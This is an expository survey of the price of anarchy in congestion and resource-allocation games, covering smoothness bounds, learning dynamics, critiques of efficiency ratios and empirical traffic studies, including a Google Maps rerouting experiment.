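When players are few and each has a noticeable effect, equilibria can be worse. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games* that the price of anarchy is 5/2 when latencies are straight lines and players are of equal size. Baruch Awerbuch and colleagues found the same bound independently. The proof follows a pattern that *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) calls a smoothness argument.

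Take any two outcomes of a game, s and s*. Work out what each player would pay if it alone switched from its choice in s to its choice in s*, while the others kept to s. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes, these hypothetical costs add up to no more than

λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s),

where C is the total cost. Now let s be an equilibrium and s* the optimum. No player gains by switching, so C(s) is at most the sum of the hypothetical costs. Therefore C(s) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s), and the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

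To find λ and μ, look at one resource with latency ax + b. Suppose it has z users in s and y users in s*. Each of the y players, if it switched alone, would find at most z + 1 users there, counting itself, so together they pay at most y(a(z + 1) + b). For whole numbers,

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

The two sides are equal when y is 1 and z is 1 or 2. By the inequality, the resource's hypothetical costs are at most 5/3 of its cost in s* plus 1/3 of its cost in s. Summing over all resources shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so its price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

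The proof for small drivers has the same form. A small driver adds negligible congestion to a road, so z + 1 becomes z. The inequality yz ≤ y² + z²/4 then gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, so the bound is 4/3. The extra 1 in the proof for large players is the congestion that a player adds to a road by moving there. This makes moving less attractive, so large players can stay in arrangements that small ones would abandon.

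Christodoulou and Koutsoupias give a three-player game that reaches a ratio of 5/2. The players are arranged in a circle, and each has a main resource and a spare resource. Each user of a resource pays the number of players using it. A player can use either its own two resources, or the main resources of both other players and the spare of the next player in the circle. If all players use their own resources, each pays 1 + 1 = 2. If all use the others' resources, each main resource has two users and each spare has one, so each player pays 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A player who switched alone to its own resources would be the third user of its main resource and the second user of its spare, and would still pay 3 + 2 = 5. No player gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium, with a total cost of 15 instead of 6.

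The equilibrium in this example depends on a tie. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) considers only equilibria with a stability margin, which roughly means that switching must raise a player's cost by at least some fixed amount, and obtains strictly smaller bounds for some classes of game. If players instead accept costs up to 10% above their best alternative, the smoothness argument still gives a bound, but it rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

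The worst case depends on the layout for large players, but not for small ones. When each player uses just one resource and all have the same options, as on parallel roads, the worst case is again 4/3, provided that nobody randomises. When all players have the same options but the options are bundles of resources, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias show that it is (5N − 2)/(2N + 1) for N players, which is 1.6 for two players and approaches 2.5 as N grows. Steep latencies do far more harm with large players than with small ones. For polynomials of degree p, the bound grows roughly like p^p for large players, compared with p/log p for small ones. All these results require coefficients of at least zero, and *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that the 5/2 bound disappears without this condition.

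Limiting the total cost also does little to limit the cost to any one player. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias describe a road with ten stages. One traveller goes the whole way, and each stage also has nine local travellers. Every stage has one short path, whose cost to each user equals its number of users, and nine long paths, which cost 10 for a single user. If the locals take separate long paths and the long-distance traveller takes the short ones, each of the 91 travellers has a cost of 10. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to take the short paths. Ten people then share each short path, so the locals still have a cost of 10, but the long-distance traveller has a cost of 10 at every stage, or 100 in all. The total rises only from 910 to 1,000, while one player's cost rises tenfold. In larger versions of this game, the gap for this player grows roughly with the square root of the number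 of players.

### Players who learn from past play

These bounds assume that the players are at an equilibrium, but real players may never reach one. They may not know what the others will do, and in some games even a powerful computer can't find an equilibrium in a reasonable time. A bound proved by a smoothness argument also holds in many of these cases.

Suppose players repeat the same game many times and adjust their choices as they go. A player has no regret if its average cost ends up no higher than if it had always used the single option that is best in hindsight. Several simple learning methods guarantee this, whatever the other players do.

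The smoothness proof uses the equilibrium condition only once, to show that each player does at least as well as it would by switching to its choice in the optimum. That choice is the same in every round, so a player with no regret also does at least as well, on average over all rounds, as it would have done by always making that choice. The other inequality, with λ and μ, holds for every pair of outcomes, so it holds in each round whether or not the round is an equilibrium. Averaging over the rounds gives the same bound, λ/(1 − μ). With straight-line latencies and players of equal size, the average total cost for players with no regret is at most 5/2 times the optimum, plus an amount that shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows.

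The players' choices need not settle down. In an example of Roughgarden's, four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and a player's cost is the number of players using the same resource, including themselves. Play can alternate forever between the even and the odd resources, with two players always sharing one resource and the other two alone. Each player's average cost is 1.5, and it would have been the same with any fixed resource, so nobody has any regret. But a player who spotted the pattern could reduce their cost to 1 every time by moving to the next resource, which is empty. If all four players used different resources, each would have a cost of 1.

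Not every bound carries over. The proof of the 4/3 limit for large players on parallel roads uses facts that are true only of equilibria without randomising. In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's game with two links, two agents who toss coins each wait 1.5 units on average instead of 1, a ratio above 4/3. But for congestion games as a whole, Roughgarden proved that smoothness always gives the lowest possible bound, so learners do no worse in the worst case than players at an equilibrium.

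### Bidding for a share

So far the players' losses have been time or congestion. Frank Kelly proposed a mechanism in which players pay money for shares of a communication link's capacity. Each player makes a bid, pays that amount, and receives a share equal to the bid divided by the sum of all bids. The link's manager needs only one number from each player and doesn't have to know what capacity is worth to them. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction always reaches the optimum, but it requires each player to report the value of every possible share.

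Let the link have size 1, and let U(d) be the value in money of a share d to a player, where each extra bit of capacity adds no more value than the one before. The whole link is sold, so the price per unit is the sum of all bids. A player who takes this price as given raises its bid until the value of a little more capacity, U′(d), equals the price. If every player does this, a little more capacity is worth the same to everyone who has a share, so the division is optimal.

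A player who realises that its own bid pushes up the price stops earlier, when

U′(d) · (1 − d) = price.

A player with a tiny share behaves almost as before, but a player with half the link stops buying when more capacity is still worth twice its price. As a result, the players who want capacity most get too little.

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, prove that the equilibrium achieves at least 3/4 of the largest possible total value. They first show that the worst case occurs when the value curves are straight lines. To do this, they replace each player's value curve with a straight line through zero that has the same slope as the curve at the equilibrium share. The equilibrium stays the same, because the condition above involves only the slopes, and the fraction of the largest possible total value that it achieves cannot rise.

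Now choose units so that the steepest line has slope 1. The optimum gives the whole link to that player, for a total of 1. At the equilibrium this player has some share d, so the price is 1 − d. Every other player with a share must value capacity at the price or more, which means at least 1 − d per unit. The total value is therefore at least

d + (1 − d)(1 − d) = d² − d + 1.

This is the formula for the average journey on Pigou's roads, and its minimum is 3/4, at d = 1/2. In the worst case, the link is worth £1 to one player and about 50p to each of very many others. The first player gets half the link and the others share the rest, for a total value of 75p. Johari and Tsitsiklis noticed the resemblance to the 4/3 bound but left open whether the two games are related. Unlike the 4/3 bound, the Kelly bound needs no limit on how sharply the value curves bend.

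With a small change to the rules, the 3/4 bound also holds on networks where players bid separately for each link. Under the original rules, if two links of different sizes lie on everyone's route, no equilibrium exists, because some player always has more of the larger link than they can use and gains by bidding less for it. Johari and Tsitsiklis restore an equilibrium by letting players request free capacity on links that nobody else bids for.

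Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, improve on the 3/4 guarantee by giving larger bids more weight. Each player's share is proportional to their bid raised to the power 1/α, and everyone pays the same price per unit. With α = 1 this is Kelly's mechanism. The equilibrium is guaranteed to achieve at least (1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)² of the optimum, which is 89% at α = 1/4 and 99% at α = 1/100. This guarantee approaches 100% as α approaches zero, but it fails at the limit. The mechanism then becomes an auction in which the highest bidders take everything, and with n players the optimum can be n/2 times as good as the equilibrium.

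In *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026) prove that repeated bidding converges to the equilibrium under three learning rules when all players use the same rule and their values are logarithmic. In simulations where players used different rules, bids sometimes failed to converge, but average payoffs stayed close to those at the equilibrium.

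### Why the open commons has no such floor

In the open commons, the total benefit at equilibrium falls toward zero as a share of the best possible total as more players join. In the Kelly mechanism, that share never falls below 75%, however many players there are. Players in both games ignore the harm they do to others, so the difference in efficiency must come from differences in that harm.

A higher bid moves capacity from other players to the bidder and money from the bidder to the manager, without using up any of the link. The link is always fully used and never overused, so value can be lost only when capacity goes to players who value it less, and the price limits how little they can value it. On a shared pasture, by contrast, each additional animal lowers the value of every animal already there, and nobody receives what the others lose.

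Adrian Vetta proved that any equilibrium achieves at least half of the best total benefit if each player gets at least what its presence adds to the total, the players together get no more than the total, and extra activity adds less and less to the total but never reduces it. Roughgarden (2015) recasts this theorem as a smoothness argument. The herders' game fails only the requirement that extra activity never reduce the total. Once the pasture holds more than the optimal number of animals, each further animal reduces the total, and with more herders the equilibrium lies further beyond that point.

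It also matters who gets the payments. Suppose n players bid for a link that is worth 1 to any of them, and the value of a share is proportional to its size. At the Nash equilibrium, each gets 1/n of the link, and the bids add up to 1 − 1/n. Johari and Tsitsiklis count only the value of the capacity, so by their measure no efficiency is lost. But with a hundred players, the manager receives 99% of that value and the players keep 1%.

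The gap can be larger when players spend effort instead of money. Ben Mazziane and colleagues point out that the Kelly game with linear values is the same game as the Tullock contest, a standard model of rivals who spend resources to win a prize. An example is a fleet with a fixed total catch, in which each boat's share depends on its days at sea. If the catch is worth 1, the equilibrium is the same as before, but fuel and labour replace the bids, and nobody receives them. With n boats, only 1/n of the catch's value is left after these expenses, which is half with two boats and 1% with a hundred.

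## When does the price of anarchy mislead?

Critics accept the proofs of the bounds on the price of anarchy, but they question whether a ratio of total costs is worth bounding and whether players ever reach the equilibria that make the ratio large.

### Adding an hour to every trip

Suppose Pigou's drivers must all take a 1-hour ferry before they reach his two roads. The ferry adds the same time to both routes, so drivers choose as before and the planner still sends half of them down each road. The average trip now takes 2 hours at the equilibrium and 1.75 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 8/7 instead of 4/3. With a 9-hour ferry it is about 1.03. With or without a ferry, the average trip is 15 minutes longer at the equilibrium than at the optimum.

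Subtracting the same amount of time from every trip raises the ratio. Suppose each driver would have spent half an hour listening to the radio anyway and can do so in the car, so half an hour of every trip is no loss. The average time lost is then 30 minutes at the equilibrium and 15 at the optimum, and the ratio is 2. The 4/3 limit doesn't apply here because it holds only for latencies ax + b with b at least zero, and the narrow road's latency is now x − 1/2.

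With a few large players, dropping that condition removes the limit. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Georgios Piliouras and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, July 2026) proves this for costs that stay positive at every number of users that can occur. One of its examples has two players, who each choose option A or B. If the first player takes B and the second takes A, each has a cost of 1. If they swap, each has a cost of 100. If both take the same option, each has a cost of 101. The outcome in which each has a cost of 100 is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone ends up with a cost of 101. Its total cost is 100 times the optimum. Replacing 100 with a million and 101 with a million and one would make the ratio a million.

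Four machines are enough to produce these costs. Each option uses two machines, and any choice by the first player shares exactly one machine with any choice by the second. A machine costs a lone user 1/2. The shared machine costs each user 1/2 in the good outcome, 99.5 in the bad equilibrium and 100.5 otherwise. A cost of 0.5 for one user and 99.5 for two fits the straight line 99x − 98.5, which is negative only when the machine has no users to bear the cost. When a cost has the form ax + b with b at least zero, doubling the users at most doubles the cost, which keeps the standard bound on the price of anarchy finite.

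Such lines occur in ordinary settings. A machine that needs 1 second per job and 1 second to reset between jobs takes 1 second for one job and 3 seconds for two, or 2x − 1 seconds for x jobs. Piliouras and colleagues add that the curves that best fit measured delays often have negative coefficients.

The best reply to this objection is that some costs have a real zero. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) argues that if we accept zero travel time as a meaningful reference point, then 4/3 of the optimal driving time is 4/3 times as bad in a precise sense. Adding a ferry also can't break the 4/3 guarantee, since it only raises the constant term b. The objection is much stronger when the costs are satisfaction scores or come from a fitted formula, because their zero is arbitrary.

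In those cases, one can use a measure that a shift doesn't change. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) measures each player's saving relative to the cost at which that player would stay away, then divides the savings at the optimum by those at the worst equilibrium. If Pigou's drivers would give up the trip at 2 hours, the ratio is 1.25/1 = 1.25. A one-hour ferry ride adds an hour to both the trip and the time at which drivers give up, so the ratio doesn't change. But the ratio depends heavily on when drivers give up, which is hard to observe. If they give up at 1 hour and 5 minutes, the ratio is 4.

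Gonczarowski and Segev measure the average loss compared with the best outcome, without needing such a number. They rescale each person's gains and losses so that one unit is the difference between that person's best and worst results among the outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. On Pigou's roads with very many drivers, that difference is almost exactly an hour, so the average loss is about 1/4, with or without the ferry. The simplest option is to report the average loss directly, as 15 minutes.

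### Equilibria that players would leave

The 5/2 bound for large players is exact because some games reach it, such as the three-player game in which everyone pays 5 at an equilibrium and 2 at the optimum. If one player switches from that equilibrium to its own resources, it still pays 5, but each of the others can then save 2 by switching too. Rosenthal's potential, which falls whenever a player gains by moving, is 12 at the bad equilibrium, 12 after one player has moved, 10 after two and 6 at the optimum, when all three have moved.

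A little doubt is enough to make players start leaving the bad equilibrium. If each player thinks there is a 10% chance that each of the others will use its own resources, the equilibrium choice costs 5.1 on average and the player's own resources cost 4.7. Piliouras and colleagues proved that the bad equilibrium has the highest potential of any outcome in this game. Players who gradually shift toward whichever option costs less move away from it, as long as each starts with some chance of taking either option. In a four-player network that also reaches 5/2, the bad equilibrium is more like a saddle point. Players who start near it may stay there for a while, but a random starting point has zero probability of leading to it.

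Ties like these occur in every game that reaches the worst-case ratio. Hill, Collins and Brown showed in September 2026, in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, that every player in such a game is exactly indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice at the optimum. This holds both without tolls and with tolls that depend only on each resource's own cost.

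The smoothness argument gives a sense of how fast the bound falls when players are not indifferent. Let S be the total extra cost that players would pay if each switched alone to its choice at the optimum, as a share of the total cost at the equilibrium. The hypothetical costs in the proof then add up to (1 + S) times the equilibrium cost, not just to the equilibrium cost or more, and the bound becomes

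λ/(1 − μ + S).

For straight-line latencies this is 2.5 when S is zero, about 2.17 when S is 0.1 and 1.67 when S is 1/3.

This makes the exact worst case unlikely, but bad equilibria can still do harm. In the game with four machines, a player who switches alone from the bad equilibrium loses 1, and each player prefers to stay as long as the chance that the other will move is below 1 in 101. Few random starting points lead there, and Piliouras and colleagues find that the average cost over all starting points is at most twice the optimum. But players rarely start at random. Two firms that have always used the expensive pair of options have good reason to keep using it. The average over starting points also has the problem with shifts, because subtracting a constant from every cost can make its ratio to the optimum as large as one likes.

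None of this affects the 4/3 bound for very many drivers who each have a negligible effect on traffic, because all their equilibria have the same total travel time. Pigou's drivers are also indifferent between the two roads at equilibrium, but if some leave the narrow road, it becomes quicker and drivers return to it.

### Drivers who overshoot

Even when each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, drivers may still fail to reach their equilibrium. Suppose there are two identical roads, and a trip on either one takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. At the equilibrium, half the drivers use each road and every trip takes half an hour. This is also the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1.

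Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, asked what happens when such drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule. Each driver has a probability of taking each road. Every day the driver lowers the probability of a road by a factor that depends on how long it took the day before, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If x is today's share on the first road, tomorrow's share is

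x / (x + (1 − x) · e^(a(2x − 1))),

where a measures how strongly the drivers react. It grows with the speed of learning and with the amount of traffic, since more traffic means longer delays to react to.

If a is below 4, a small disturbance dies out and traffic returns to an even split. If a is 10 and 60% of drivers start on the first road, 17% take it the next day, 99% the day after and fewer than 1% the day after that. From then on, nearly everyone switches roads every day to avoid congestion, which congests the other road. The average trip takes almost an hour, close to twice the optimum.

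Piliouras and colleagues extended this to two identical roads with latency xᵖ. The equilibrium is stable if a is below 2^(p+1)/p. Above that, traffic eventually alternates between two states, and as the drivers' reactions get stronger, the average travel time approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum, because a road takes 1 hour when it carries everyone and (1/2)ᵖ hours when it carries half of them. For p = 4, the power that transport planners usually assume, the ratio approaches 16, whereas the average travel time at equilibrium is at most about 2.15 times the optimum in any network with such latencies.

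This two-day cycle is regular, but unequal roads can produce chaos in the mathematical sense. Chotibut and colleagues proved that if the equilibrium is any split other than half and half, enough traffic makes the daily shares chaotic. Some starting points then have paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other but never stay together. The share of drivers on each road, averaged over many days, still equals the equilibrium share, so someone who looked only at average traffic counts would conclude that the drivers were in equilibrium.

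One objection is that drivers would notice, since on the identical roads anyone who stuck to one road would find it nearly empty every other day and would roughly halve their average travel time. Because the drivers in the example don't do this, they have high regret, and the bounds for players without regret don't apply to them. Learning rules that guarantee no regret do so by reacting less and less strongly over time. Chotibut and colleagues answer that with heavy traffic this guarantee may take hold only after a very long chaotic period, and that it may never take hold if traffic keeps growing.

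How worrying this is depends on how quickly real players react. Piliouras and colleagues argue that players cannot choose a safe reaction speed, because it depends on the total traffic and on the power p, and they cite work in which groups that learn at different speeds also become chaotic. But memory loss can prevent chaos, according to the subtitle of *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022). Most commuters also have habits, and the stable case describes drivers who barely react to yesterday's delay. The cycle is most plausible where many players get the same information at the same time and respond by the same rule.

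### Almost in equilibrium

Most real play probably falls between exact equilibrium and wild swings around it. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, study this middle case, where every driver's route takes at most a fraction ε longer than the quickest one. For very many small drivers and polynomial latencies of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, they find that when ε is small, the total cost can differ from the equilibrium cost by a fraction of at most about √(dε), in either direction.

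That is reassuring, because the difference goes to zero as ε does. The ordinary price-of-anarchy bounds can't show this. For straight-line latencies and tiny ε, they only guarantee that the cost is between 3/4 and 4/3 of the equilibrium cost.

But the square root of a small tolerance is much larger than the tolerance itself. If drivers accept routes 1% slower than the quickest, total travel time can be about 10% higher or lower than at equilibrium with straight-line latencies, and about 20% with degree four. Cheng and Jiang give an example in which travel time falls, using ten copies of Pigou's two roads, one after another. At the equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road each time, for a trip of 10 hours. Suppose instead that a different tenth of the drivers takes the wide road in each copy. Each narrow road then carries 90% of the traffic and takes 0.9 hours, so everyone's trip takes 9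 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. The quickest route, which uses all the narrow roads, takes 9 hours. Everyone saves 9% of the equilibrium time by accepting a route about 1% slower than the quickest.

Small differences add up in this way only on some networks. If a network is made of pieces joined end to end or side by side, with no crossing shortcut like Braess's, and no route has more than h roads, then for small ε the total can fall by a fraction of at most about hε and rise by at most ε. On a single copy of Pigou's roads, a 1% tolerance can therefore change the total by only about 1%.

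A price of anarchy of 1.05 on some network shouldn't be read as a precise estimate of waste, because a slight indifference among drivers could account for all of that waste or double it. Cheng and Jiang's result doesn't resolve the overshooting problem, though, because the bad days of the two-day cycle are far from an equilibrium, with nearly all drivers on a road that takes an hour while the other is almost empty.

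### What a total leaves out

When the price of anarchy compares totals, it can be large even if nothing is wasted. Two papers on shared computers, *How to measure efficiency?* (2007) and *Non-Cooperative Scheduling of Multiple Bag-of-Task Applications* (2007), contain the same kind of example. Suppose ten users share a machine. Nine have tasks that take an hour each, and the tenth has tasks that take a hundredth of an hour. At the equilibrium each user gets a tenth of the machine's time, so they finish 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 tasks an hour in total. The largest possible total is 100, which requires giving the whole machine to the user with the short tasks. This is about nine times the equilibrium total, and with more users the ratio can grow without limit. Yet at the equilibrium no user could finish more tasks without another finishing fewer. Both papers conclude that one should instead measure the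 distance from the equilibrium to the nearest outcome with this property, which is zero in this example.

Defenders of the ratio can reply that the problem is the total it compares. Counting tasks values a short one the same as a long one, which few users would accept, and a planner need not add up players' outcomes at all. Shilov and colleagues tried several ways of combining players' savings on a small network with two travellers, one of whom cares more about time and the other more about money, and compared a toll of 4 on the congested road with no toll. When they added the savings, the toll raised the ratio from 1.055 to 1.086, so it seemed harmful. When they multiplied the savings, the toll lowered the ratio from 1.134 to 1.057. When they looked only at the traveller who saved less, the ratio was 1.143 with or without the toll.

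They found similar disagreements in a simulation of 14,178 trips in Zurich by business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers. Tripling one of the low tolls made traffic much more efficient when measured by total savings, but no toll in the range they tried was better than having none when measured by the savings of the worst-off group. Ranking policies by an efficiency ratio therefore requires first deciding how to compare one person's loss with another's.

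The usual ratio also takes the number of users as fixed. Suppose there is only Pigou's narrow road, and the trip is worth exactly an hour of travel to every driver. Drivers keep coming until the trip takes an hour, so everyone drives and nobody gains anything. If the planner can only route the drivers who turn up, no improvement is possible and the price of anarchy is 1. If the planner can also ask drivers to stay at home, the total gain is largest when half of them do, and the other half then gain half an hour each. The ratio of benefits is infinite. If staying at home instead counts as a loss of an hour, the game is identical to Pigou's two roads and the ratio is 4/3. The same road and drivers can therefore give a ratio of 1, 4/3 or infinity, and the ratio of 1 is the least informative because congestion has removed the road's entire value.

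Guarantees also exist for players who choose how much to use. Wang, Doan and Chen (2013), in *Price of Anarchy for Non-atomic Congestion Games with Stochastic Demands*, mention a weaker bound by Chau and Sim for traffic that responds to travel time. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*, analysed a link whose capacity can grow at a cost and whose manager sets the price equal to the marginal cost of capacity. They measure surplus as the users' value minus the cost of the capacity, so users who take less or stay away affect the result. The surplus at equilibrium is at least 4√2 − 5 times the optimum, a loss of at most about 34%. That bound depends on the price, which an open road or fishery doesn't have.

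### A guarantee is not a forecast

Most of these objections have less force when the price of anarchy is used as a bound rather than a prediction. Roughgarden points out that an upper bound on the price of anarchy applies to every equilibrium, so nobody has to predict which one the players will reach. If the worst equilibrium is unstable, the bound is pessimistic but still true. He concedes that the bound means little if the players never reach an equilibrium, which is why he extended it to players without regret.

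The price of anarchy misleads when people read the guarantee as a forecast. On Pigou's roads, the ratio is 4/3 only at one level of traffic. With half as many drivers or fewer, everyone takes the narrow road both at equilibrium and at the optimum, so the ratio is 1. With twice as many it is 8/7, and with ten times as many about 1.03. On larger networks the ratio can rise and fall several times as traffic grows, as the curves in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) show. *Selfishness need not be bad* (Wu, Möhring and colleagues, 2017) proved that with the latencies planners usually assume for roads, the ratio tends to 1 in very heavy traffic. With these degree-four latencies, the difference between the ratio and 1 shrinks at least as fast as 1/T⁴, where T is the total traffic.

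According to *On the Price of Anarchy of Highly Congested Nonatomic Network Games* (2016), if the price of anarchy on a set of parallel roads tends to 1 as traffic grows, adding a fixed time to each road doesn't change that, provided that latencies keep rising without limit. The fixed times become negligible compared with the delays from congestion.

A guarantee is most useful to someone who has to design a network or a set of rules before knowing the traffic. For a particular road network with known traffic, it is better to calculate the equilibrium and the optimum. The guarantee may also be too weak to be useful. Suppose 100 players choose between two identical links, and each player's delay equals the number of players on its link. At the optimum each has a delay of 50, so a guarantee of 5/2 allows an average delay of 125. The worst outcome, with everyone on the same link, gives each player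 a delay of 100. A player who chooses a link by tossing a coin has an expected delay of 50.5, whatever the others do.

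## How large is the gap on real roads and in real fisheries?

Bounds on the price of anarchy limit how bad an equilibrium can be. Finding out how bad a particular one is on a road network requires comparing the current total travel time with the total at the optimum. Detectors and phones can measure the current total, but the optimum has to be calculated, because no city has ever routed all its drivers by plan. Many published ratios for real roads use a calculated equilibrium as well.

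### Ratios calculated from a model

Youn and colleagues calculated both totals. For Boston they took the principal roads from Google Maps, with 88 junctions, and measured the lengths and counted the lanes. They assumed a speed of 35 miles an hour on every empty road and a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour per lane. The time to drive along a road was then

empty-road time × (1 + 0.2 × (traffic / capacity)¹⁰).

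Under this formula, travel time on a road at half its capacity is almost the same as on an empty one. It is 20% longer at capacity and more than twice as long at 20% over capacity.

The price of anarchy for trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common reached about 1.30, at 10,000 vehicles an hour. It reached 1.24 between London's Borough and Farringdon Underground stations. In New York, it reached 1.28 for trips from Washington Market Park to the Queens Midtown Tunnel, at 12,000 vehicles an hour. Youn and colleagues describe the Boston result as drivers wasting 30% of their travel time, but the waste is 30% of the optimal time, or 23% of the time drivers actually spend.

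These estimates are high, partly because each figure is the largest ratio found as the traffic varied. At most traffic levels the ratio was lower. The calculations also sent all the traffic between one pair of points, as the road-closure calculations did. In the Boston calculation, enough cars to fill five lanes all went from one square to one park. Youn and colleagues report similar results for other pairs of points, but real city traffic has thousands of origins and destinations at once.

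The tenth power in the formula that Youn and colleagues used also affects the ratio. Transport planners more often use the fourth power and a factor of 0.15, which makes delay build up more gently. For example, two roads might connect the same places, each with a capacity of 4,000 vehicles an hour. The direct road takes 20 minutes when empty and the bypass takes 30. On these roads, the ratio never exceeds about 1.21 with the planners' formula, but it reaches 1.31 with the one Youn and colleagues used.

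Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks: Data-Driven Evaluation and Reduction Strategies*, tried to learn the formula relating delay to traffic from data instead of assuming it. They had the average speed on more than 13,000 stretches of road in eastern Massachusetts for every minute of 2012, and from these speeds they inferred how many vehicles were on each road. They assumed that drivers were in equilibrium, each taking the quickest route available, and searched for the formula that came closest to making this true of the inferred traffic. They also adjusted their estimate of how many people travel between each pair of places until the predicted traffic matched the inferred traffic. They then used the model to calculate the equilibrium and the optimum for two parts of the region's highway network.

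This is a clear improvement on a handbook formula, because the delays come from the same roads as the traffic. But the method assumes that drivers are in equilibrium. If many took slow routes out of habit, the program would treat their choices as evidence about the roads, and the estimated delays would be wrong. The method also has to infer traffic from speed, which is hardest in a jam, when cars are slow and few get through.

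### Ratios from observed trips

Singapore's National Science Experiment recorded the daily movements of thousands of school students. Researchers used the records to identify each student's route to school, its travel time and the other routes available by the same means of transport. Students mostly took the same route from day to day, and few could have saved much time by switching. The researchers estimated the "empirical price of anarchy" at between 1.11 and 1.22.

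The two findings from Singapore are consistent with an equilibrium, in which each traveller is close to their own best route but total travel time is still above the optimum. The range is lower than the peaks in Boston, London and New York, as one would expect when it is measured on ordinary mornings rather than at the worst traffic level. But the students were a small share of the travellers on Singapore's roads, and some went by bus or metro, where choosing a route does little to delay others.

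Studies that use observed trips also need a calculated optimum. No routing can make trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so dividing the observed travel time by the empty-road time gives an upper limit on the price of anarchy. The limit can be very loose, because it counts all congestion as waste, including congestion that no routing could avoid. On the direct road and the bypass, with 12,000 vehicles an hour, the average trip takes 2.2 times as long as on an empty direct road, but only 1.01 times as long as at the optimum.

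### Why the gap depends on traffic

The same two roads show how the ratio changes through the day. The table uses the planners' usual formula.

| Vehicles per hour | Average trip at equilibrium (minutes) | Average trip at the optimum (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 1.00 |
| 4,000 | 23.0 | 22.8 | 1.01 |
| 5,400 | 30.0 | 24.7 | 1.21 |
| 8,000 | 30.7 | 28.2 | 1.09 |
| 12,000 | 43.8 | 43.2 | 1.01 |

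In light traffic, everyone takes the direct road, and a planner would send them there too, since an extra car hardly delays anyone. At about 3,600 vehicles an hour, each driver delays the others enough that the planner would start sending some cars to the bypass. Drivers ignore the delay they cause others, so they keep to the direct road until it is as slow as the bypass, at about 5,400 vehicles an hour. The price of anarchy climbs quickly between these two points, then falls as additional drivers choose the bypass themselves.

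In very heavy traffic both roads are well over capacity, and congestion accounts for a growing share of travel time. At 12,000 vehicles an hour, it accounts for more than half of the trip on the direct road and about a third on the bypass. Under the planners' formula, the delay an extra driver causes others is always four times the driver's own congestion delay. As congestion's share of each trip grows, a route's travel time therefore becomes a better guide to the delay a driver would cause others there, and drivers who avoid congestion for their own sake end up close to where the planner would put them. The ratio of 1.01 at 12,000 vehicles an hour does not mean the roads work well, since trips take more than twice as long as in light traffic.

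A real network has many routes, and each can produce its own rise and fall. The curve that Youn and colleagues calculated for Boston has several peaks. When they averaged over many pairs of places in their model networks with linear latencies, the peaks merged into a single hump, highest roughly where the delay due to traffic equalled the fixed delay.

Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games over the Multivariate Demand Space*, proved that when the traffic between every pair of places can vary separately, the ratio changes smoothly almost everywhere. Kinks can occur only where a route comes into use or drops out, either at the equilibrium or at the optimum. When latencies are straight lines, any change of routes in the optimum also happens in the equilibrium, at twice the traffic. On Pigou's roads, the planner starts to use the wide road at half the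 original traffic, and the drivers start to use it at the full amount, where the ratio reaches 4/3.

Wang and colleagues also show that when latency is a straight-line function of traffic, the ratio for any set of routes in use is largest at the edge of the range of traffic over which that set stays in use. A search for the worst traffic pattern therefore needs to check only the points where the set of routes in use changes. They illustrate the theory on Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 528 pairs of origins and destinations.

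A small error in the measured traffic causes only a small error in a published ratio, but the ratio can change quickly with traffic just before a kink. On the direct road and the bypass, the ratio is 1.13 at 5,000 vehicles an hour and 1.21 at 5,400, so an 8% error in the traffic count would account for most of the difference between the bottom and the top of the Singapore range.

### A small step toward the optimum

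All of this evidence compares current conditions with a calculated optimum. In an experiment, Google instead moved some real traffic in the direction a planner would want and measured the effect. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the experiment in *The power of collaboration*, and Google's researchers and their co-authors published it in *Nature Cities*.

In each of ten large US cities, the researchers picked roughly 100 stretches of road that were regularly congested. They then changed the routing program in Google Maps to add a penalty to these stretches. The program recommended avoiding them when another route had a similar travel time on a similar kind of road. Over six months, the researchers switched the change on and off for each city as a whole on alternating days, to compare days with and without it. Fewer than 2% of the observed trips got a different recommendation.

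Switching a whole city is important to the design because diverting a random half of the drivers would also have made the roads emptier for the other half, and comparing the two groups would have missed most of the benefit.

Speeds on the chosen stretches rose by about 2%, and fuel use per unit of distance fell by 0.5% to 1% there. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. The benefit varied by city, with speeds on the chosen stretches rising by 4.6% in Los Angeles and 3.3% in Atlanta, according to Interia's *Mapy Google celowo kierowały na objazdy. Zaskakujący test w miastach*, a report on a Polish news site.

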